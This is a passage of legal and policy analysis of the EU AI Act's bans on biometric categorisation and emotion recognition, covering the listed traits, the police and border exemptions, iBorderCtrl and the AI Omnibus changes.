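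Kosinski and Wang doubt that law can solve the problem, since hackers and foreign intelligence services will ignore it. They conclude that gay people's safety ultimately depends on tolerance. Their doubt is a reason not to expect too much of a ban, but vendors, employers and advertisers in the EU do have to worry about fines. Dawei Wang's conclusion was closer to the coalition's. He argued that the burden should shift to companies and governments, because people can't protect themselves by masking and blurring their pictures.

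### The traits left out

The adopted ban, in Article 5(1)(g), is much narrower than the coalition's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that five conditions must all hold: someone sells or uses an AI system, it is a biometric categorisation system, it sorts people individually, it does so from their biometric data, and its purpose is to infer a trait on the Act's list. The ban does, however, cover even a system that merely "claims to be capable" of such deductions. One of the Commission's examples is deducing someone's religion from their face or tattoos.

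| Trait in the coalition's paper | In Article 5(1)(g)? |
|---|---|
| Sex | No |
| Gender and gender identity | No |
| Race | Yes |
| Ethnic origin | Not named |
| Membership of a national minority | No |
| Migration or citizenship status | No |
| Political orientation | Yes, as political opinions |
| Social origin or class | No |
| Language or dialect | No |
| Trade union membership | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes, along with sex life |
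| Religion or philosophical orientation | Yes, as beliefs |
| Disability | No |

The Act includes only five of the thirteen traits on the coalition's list. The coalition introduced that list with "including", which would have let courts add other traits, whereas the Act's list is closed. The Act also has no equivalent to the proposed ban on all categorisation in public spaces, workplaces and education.

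The omission of ethnic origin may matter less than it seems, because courts could treat much ethnic sorting as sorting by race. Rights groups still asked in January 2025 for the ban to also cover ethnicity and gender identity, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*. The Commission's guidelines, published a few weeks later, kept to the list in the Act.

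The guidelines also show how little can separate race from its proxies. In the Commission's view, the Act bans software that is claimed to deduce race from a voice but allows software that sorts people by skin colour, because the second reports a visible feature and leaves any conclusion about race to the user. This is a more obvious version of the coalition's hair colour problem. The Future of Privacy Forum also expects difficulty with systems whose designers avoid an explicit inference but make the same outcome possible.

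The ban in Article 5(1)(g) probably does not cover image generators that reproduce the stereotypes behind trait inference, because a model that alters a picture does not assign anyone to a category. Datta and colleagues tested two image models released in 2025 by Google and OpenAI. Both companies' systems refused requests to identify whether a person in a photograph was gay. But Google's model almost always complied when asked to make a face look "gay" or "straight", and OpenAI's refused only 17% to 30% of such requests. A classifier could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy.

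### Labelling data to find bias

Article 5(1)(g) exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets from its ban. There is a good case for this, because a company that wants to know whether its facial recognition fails more often on black women has to know which pictures show black women. The Commission notes that the Act may even require such labelling, since developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias. It also gives the example of sorting patients' images by skin colour to help diagnose cancer.

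The coalition's physiognomy ban, as drafted, contained no exception for bias checks or medicine. Datta and colleagues, who are severe critics of physiognomy, used software to estimate the apparent gender of the computer-generated faces in their experiment to balance the sample. The coalition's wording would have forbidden a company from doing the same with photographs of real customers.

Campaigners could answer that developers should ask people to describe themselves, which is more accurate and involves no inference. That works for a new dataset of people who have agreed to take part, but not for millions of existing pictures. A narrow exception with strict conditions seems better than none. The AI Omnibus has since moved the law further in this direction. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a new Article 4a lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as data on race or health,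 to find and correct bias, though the law firm VdA points out that they may do so only where strictly necessary.

### The law enforcement clause

After the words on labelling and filtering, Article 5(1)(g) also exempts the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) takes this to mean that the ban does not apply to law enforcement authorities at all. Investigate Europe likewise writes that police will be free to use systems that infer race, religion or political opinions. The grammar lends some support to this reading, because the phrase comes after an "or" and neither "lawfully acquired" nor "datasets" clearly applies to it.

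On the narrow reading, the clause only lets police organise biometric data they already hold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 30* supports this reading, because it describes the exemption as covering lawfully acquired data sets and gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. The Commission's guidelines adopt the same reading. Their police example is a child sexual abuse investigation in which officers filter images by features such as age, eye colour, scars or the length of a suspect's fingers to identify victims and find links between cases.

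The Act's legal basis also supports the narrow reading. One of its recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, cites the EU's data protection powers as the basis for the Act's restrictions on police use of biometric categorisation. It is hard to see why legislators would have needed that basis if the ban did not bind the police. The narrow reading is the better one, but it relies on recitals and non-binding guidelines to clarify a badly drafted sentence, so a police force would have some basis for arguing the broad reading.

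Investigate Europe traces the exception partly to French lobbying. In a paper sent to the Council on 24 November 2023, two weeks before the final deal, the French government called it "very important to preserve the possibility of searching for a person" who expresses a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge or accessory. It limited this request to people involved in violent extremism or posing a terrorist risk.

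The paper shows that at least one government, France, wanted police to be able to search by signs of belief, but not that it wanted software to infer belief from faces. Since the Commission excludes accessories from biometric categorisation, police could run the search France described without relying on the law enforcement clause.

Three cases show how far the two versions of the ban differ.

A shop might guess customers' sex to choose which advertisement to show them. The coalition would have banned this on two grounds, because a shop is a publicly accessible space and sex is on the coalition's list. The Act allows it, but the shop has had to inform customers since 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether the shop must also meet the high-risk requirements. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) treats all biometric categorisation outside the ban as high-risk,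 but the Commission links that class to the sensitive data listed in EU data protection law, and sex is not on that list. Even if EDRi is right, the requirements do not apply yet, because the AI Omnibus postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

On either reading of the clause, police may lawfully filter seized photographs by hair colour to find a red-haired suspect. Hair colour is not a listed trait, so the ban would not have applied even without an exemption. That should change if officers filter for dark hair to pick out people of a particular ethnic origin. On the narrow reading, the ban could cover a system intended for that purpose, as a means of inferring race. An outsider would find it hard to prove what the officers intended.

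If police used software to infer religion from faces in footage of a crowd, the AI Act would forbid it on the narrow reading but not on the broad one. Even on the broad reading, the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement would still prohibit profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, including religious beliefs. But under that rule the person has to show that discrimination resulted, usually after the event and often without knowing that the software was used. A clear ban in the AI Act would have stopped police from using the software in the first place.

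## The emotion recognition ban and its gaps for police and borders

Article 5(1)(f) forbids selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. Whether the ban protects someone depends on their role at the time. A supermarket may not use cameras to check whether its cashiers are happy, but it may use them to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery. Both examples come from guidelines the European Commission published two days after the ban took effect.

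The guidelines define both settings broadly. The workplace includes home offices, cars and building sites, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education covers public and private institutions at every level, including online courses and admissions tests. The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| Use | Does the ban cover it? |
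|---|---|
| Software scores an applicant's emotions in a job interview | Yes |
| Software reports the emotional tone of a team's video calls | Yes |
| An employer's software looks for signs of burnout or depression | Yes |
| A call centre measures its customers' impatience | No |
| A language app reads a learner's emotions | Only if a school requires students to use the app |
| Exam software tracks a student's eyes to catch cheating | Only if it also detects emotions such as anxiety |
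| A camera warns a lorry driver who is getting tired | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| A device detects dangerous stress in someone handling hazardous chemicals | No, if the employer uses the data only for safety |

In shops, the ban on emotion recognition protects workers but not customers. The Commission expressly leaves out systems aimed at customers, including "intelligent billboards" that adapt their advertisements to the people looking at them. Investigate Europe was therefore wrong to report, days before the ban took effect, that it would stop companies from tracking customers in shops to analyse what they intend to buy. A shop that used such a system could still break data protection law or the Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation. Investigate Europe also called it unclear whether recruiters could use the technology on applicants, which was a fair doubt until the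 guidelines appeared.

The Commission also reads the ban as allowing some uses for training. A call centre may analyse its employees' emotions to train them if the results do not reach personnel managers or affect anyone's promotion. A college may do the same in role-play for trainee actors or teachers if the results do not count towards their qualification. Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for training, so a court could reject this reading. Employees would also find it hard to check who had seen the results.

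### Emotions, intentions and physical states

The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes in another post from its series on the prohibitions, *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, that intentions seem to fall outside the ban. It gives the example of software that analyses an employee's face in video calls to predict whether they will resign.

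The Commission says the ban covers inferring both emotions and intentions, and the Dutch data protection authority agrees. This makes sense because an employer could otherwise avoid the ban by using the same software to infer intentions instead of emotions. But legislators could have used a defined term that included intentions and chose narrower wording, so a court may still find the think tank's narrower reading persuasive.

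The definition of emotion recognition excludes physical states, so neither the ban nor the high-risk rules for emotion recognition apply to fatigue detectors. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that pain and fatigue also show on the face and can look like emotions. Vendors have an incentive to sell boredom detectors as fatigue detectors to avoid the rules.

Software that only records visible expressions is also outside the definition. The Commission says a broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera. A supermarket could presumably count its cashiers' smiles and reprimand those who smile least, as long as it did not use the count to infer how they felt. This exclusion is consistent with the scientific objection to emotion recognition, because the software does not infer feelings, but it does not protect the cashiers' privacy.

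### The medical and safety exception

In its 2024 guide to the Act, EDRi called the exception for medical or safety reasons "a concerning loophole". Rights groups warned in January 2025 that vendors could relabel emotion recognition products as safety tools to get around the ban.

The guidelines published the following month close much of this gap. Therapeutic uses must involve CE-marked medical devices. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not count. An employer must have an explicit need, check whether a less intrusive method would work, and use the data for nothing else. General monitoring of stress or well-being does not qualify. The Commission allows emotion recognition that assists autistic employees and students or improves accessibility for blind and deaf people, which is close to the assistive exemption the coalition requested in 2022.

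The Commission's examples of emotion recognition include software that infers that a student is furious and about to become violent, but the Commission does not say whether a school could use such an aggression detector for safety reasons. A vendor could argue that preventing an attack protects life and health. It would be harder to show that the detector is necessary, especially if it is as unreliable as the American one that reacted to coughing.

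### What police and border authorities may do

Police and border authorities may use emotion recognition on suspects, travellers and asylum seekers. Parliament had voted to ban this, but the final Act classes it as high-risk. For example, the Commission says a crowd control system that looks for angry faces would not normally fall under the ban. Even if the system also scans the security staff at a football stadium, the Commission considers it lawful under Article 5(1)(f), because assessing the staff is not its purpose.

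The Act's transparency rules are weakest for police and migration authorities. Organisations that use emotion recognition must normally inform the people exposed to it, but EDRi notes that this duty does not apply to law enforcement uses. The legal scholar Niovi Vavoula explains in *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that only the Commission and national authorities can see. That section need not include details of the training data or a summary of the assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. A person whom the software wrongly marks as deceptive may therefore never learn that it exists, which would make it hard to complain.

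Providers can also decide for themselves that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. Vavoula expects providers of most migration systems to do this. Providers of emotion recognition systems probably could not, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and scoring a traveller's face for signs of deceit looks like profiling.

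The national security exemption goes further by removing a system from the Act entirely. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses it. An intelligence agency could therefore use emotion recognition even on its own staff. Investigate Europe obtained minutes of a November 2022 meeting at which France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs".

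The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for national security. A police force that also uses such a system against ordinary crime must follow the Act for that use, so Investigate Europe goes too far in concluding that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on political protests. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Investigate Europe that the EU's Court of Justice interprets national security exceptions very restrictively and expects governments to justify them. But someone has to bring a case before the Court can rule, and campaigners complain that countries lack clear procedures for checking whether a claimed threat is real.

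The Act sets a separate timetable for AI in the EU's large migration and police databases, such as Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and ETIAS, the planned travel authorisation system. Vavoula explains that AI components in use before 2 August 2027 need not comply with the Act until 31 December 2030. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply in the meantime, although *Automating Authority*, a report by Statewatch, which monitors policing and civil liberties, calls the delay a "total exemption" until 2030. Vavoula's examples of AI in these databases are risk profiling and facial recognition, so the delay probably matters more for those than for emotion recognition.

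### How the Act would treat iBorderCtrl

iBorderCtrl was a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million of EU money and partners in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. Before travelling, a person would sit at a webcam and answer questions from an animated border guard. Software analysed tiny facial movements for signs of lying and produced a risk score for the human guard at the border. In the developers' early test on about 30 volunteers, some of whom they had told to lie, the software was right about three quarters of the time.

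That would be a poor result at a real border. If 20 of every 1,000 travellers lied, and the software correctly classified three quarters of both the liars and the honest travellers, it would catch 15 liars and flag 245 honest travellers. Only about 6% of the people it flagged would be lying. The test is also weak evidence about real travellers, who have far more at stake than volunteers acting out a lie.

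Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency for access to the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. In December 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of the agency's refusal but let it withhold other material to protect the developers' commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023, and neither court had to decide whether the lie detector was lawful.

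The AI Act would not ban iBorderCtrl today, because a traveller at a border is neither at work nor in education. It would be high-risk as an emotion recognition system if lying counts as an intention. If lying does not, iBorderCtrl would still be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk migration systems includes polygraphs and similar tools. The Act's exemption for research before a product reaches the market would cover the laboratory test, but not trials in real-world conditions. Developers could still run a trial on real travellers if they followed the Act's testing rules.

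It is less clear who would check a finished lie detector that analyses faces. Vavoula writes that providers of migration systems assess their own compliance, while EDRi says that biometric systems need an outside assessment, and the lie detector belongs to both groups. Travellers might have a right to be told about the analysis, since a routine border interview is not obviously a criminal investigation. The system would not appear in the public part of the EU database.

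If the border agency used the same software to interview people applying to become guards, the Commission's guidelines would treat that as banned. The agency's guards could still use the software to help decide whom to let into the country.

### Does the split make sense?

In *EU AI Act* (2023), a press release issued the day after the political deal, EDRi said that the ban "illogically omits the most harmful uses of all", namely those in policing, border control and migration. Jakubowska's signed comment in the release concerns live facial recognition and the overall package on biometric surveillance, which she called "at best lukewarm". In her own remarks on the deal, she welcomed the ban at work and in education as a win, but called it incoherent to treat police and migration uses as only high-risk. In June, she had also called Parliament's wider but still partial ban incoherent.

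Jakubowska and ten others contributed to *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the coalition's joint analysis of the final text. It welcomed the partial bans as a signal that the EU was prepared to draw red lines, but argued that their loopholes could make some forms of surveillance seem legitimate. It also said that none of the bans "meaningfully apply to the migration context".

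The analysis also makes a legal mistake in saying that the Act prohibits emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in workplaces and education but allows both for police and migration authorities. This is right about emotion recognition, apart from the medical and safety exception. But the ban on categorisation applies across all sectors, including shops, websites and public authorities, though how far it binds the police depends on the disputed law enforcement clause. Migration authorities have no exemption of their own, so the ban should stop an asylum office from using software to guess an applicant's religion or sexual orientation from their face.

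The Act itself supports the charge of incoherence. Recital 44 explains the ban, beginning with "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition. It says that expressions vary across cultures, situations and even within one person, and lists the key shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three tests in their 2019 review, which the Commission cites in its guidelines. The recital does not use the word "pseudoscience", but its objections are close to Jakubowska's, and none is specific to offices or schools. The cultural objection is particularly serious at a border, where officers deal with people from all over the world.

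Defenders of the split can point to the recital's other reason, the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee can't easily refuse a camera that the employer installs, whereas a customer can usually go to another shop. This is a reasonable ground for treating workers and shoppers differently, but it doesn't explain why the ban leaves out suspects and asylum seekers, who can't walk away and may lose much more than a job. Vavoula points out that the Act's own recitals describe people subject to migration systems as often "particularly vulnerable" and dependent on the authorities' decisions.

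Some governments argued that a wider ban would be disproportionate. At a meeting of EU ambassadors on 29 November 2023, according to minutes obtained by Investigate Europe, Denmark wanted any ban to be proportionate and limited to cases where the technology might discriminate. Portugal, Slovakia and the Netherlands also criticised extending prohibitions to law enforcement. Proportionality is a fair test, because police sometimes have to prevent serious harm, and a permanent ban could rule out a tool that later proved useful. But a tool's benefits can outweigh its harms only if it works. Denmark's condition about discrimination also seems to be met, since emotion recognition can lead to discriminatory outcomes, according to Recital 44.

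Police organisations also lobbied. In a document obtained by Statewatch, an informal group of European police officers took credit for "important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". The changes listed include the classification of systems, remote biometrics and exceptions for law enforcement. Emotion recognition is not listed, so the document shows that police influenced the Act but not that they secured this exemption.

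A better reply is that other laws still bind the police. The Act leaves data protection law in place and states that Article 5 does not affect prohibitions under other EU law. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that the exemptions would have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The case concerned customers as well as employees, so data protection law went further than the AI Act's ban would have.

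However, Budapest Bank was a private company, and police work under separate data protection rules. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Investigate Europe that oversight mostly begins after a violation, and that the people affected often lack the power to complain or don't trust that anyone will take them seriously. Police have no general permission to use emotion recognition, as Ekker rightly says, but secret registration makes the legal limits harder to enforce.

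### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, did not change the wording of the emotion recognition ban. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including police and border uses of emotion recognition, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The AI Omnibus attributes the delay to late preparation of technical standards and of the national bodies that will apply the rules.

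The delay can last much longer for public authorities. If an authority starts using a high-risk system before 2 December 2027, it and the provider have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly before then. A police force that wants to delay compliance therefore has a reason to buy early. Until the requirements apply, the main legal limits on police use of emotion recognition come from data protection law and fundamental rights.

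Legislators can extend the list of prohibited practices, as they did in the Omnibus. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, both from 2 December 2026. Under Article 112(1), the Commission must assess every year whether the list needs changing and report to Parliament and the Council, but it cannot add a prohibition by itself. Extending the emotion recognition ban to police and borders would take a new law backed by the Council, where governments resisted the wider ban in 2023.
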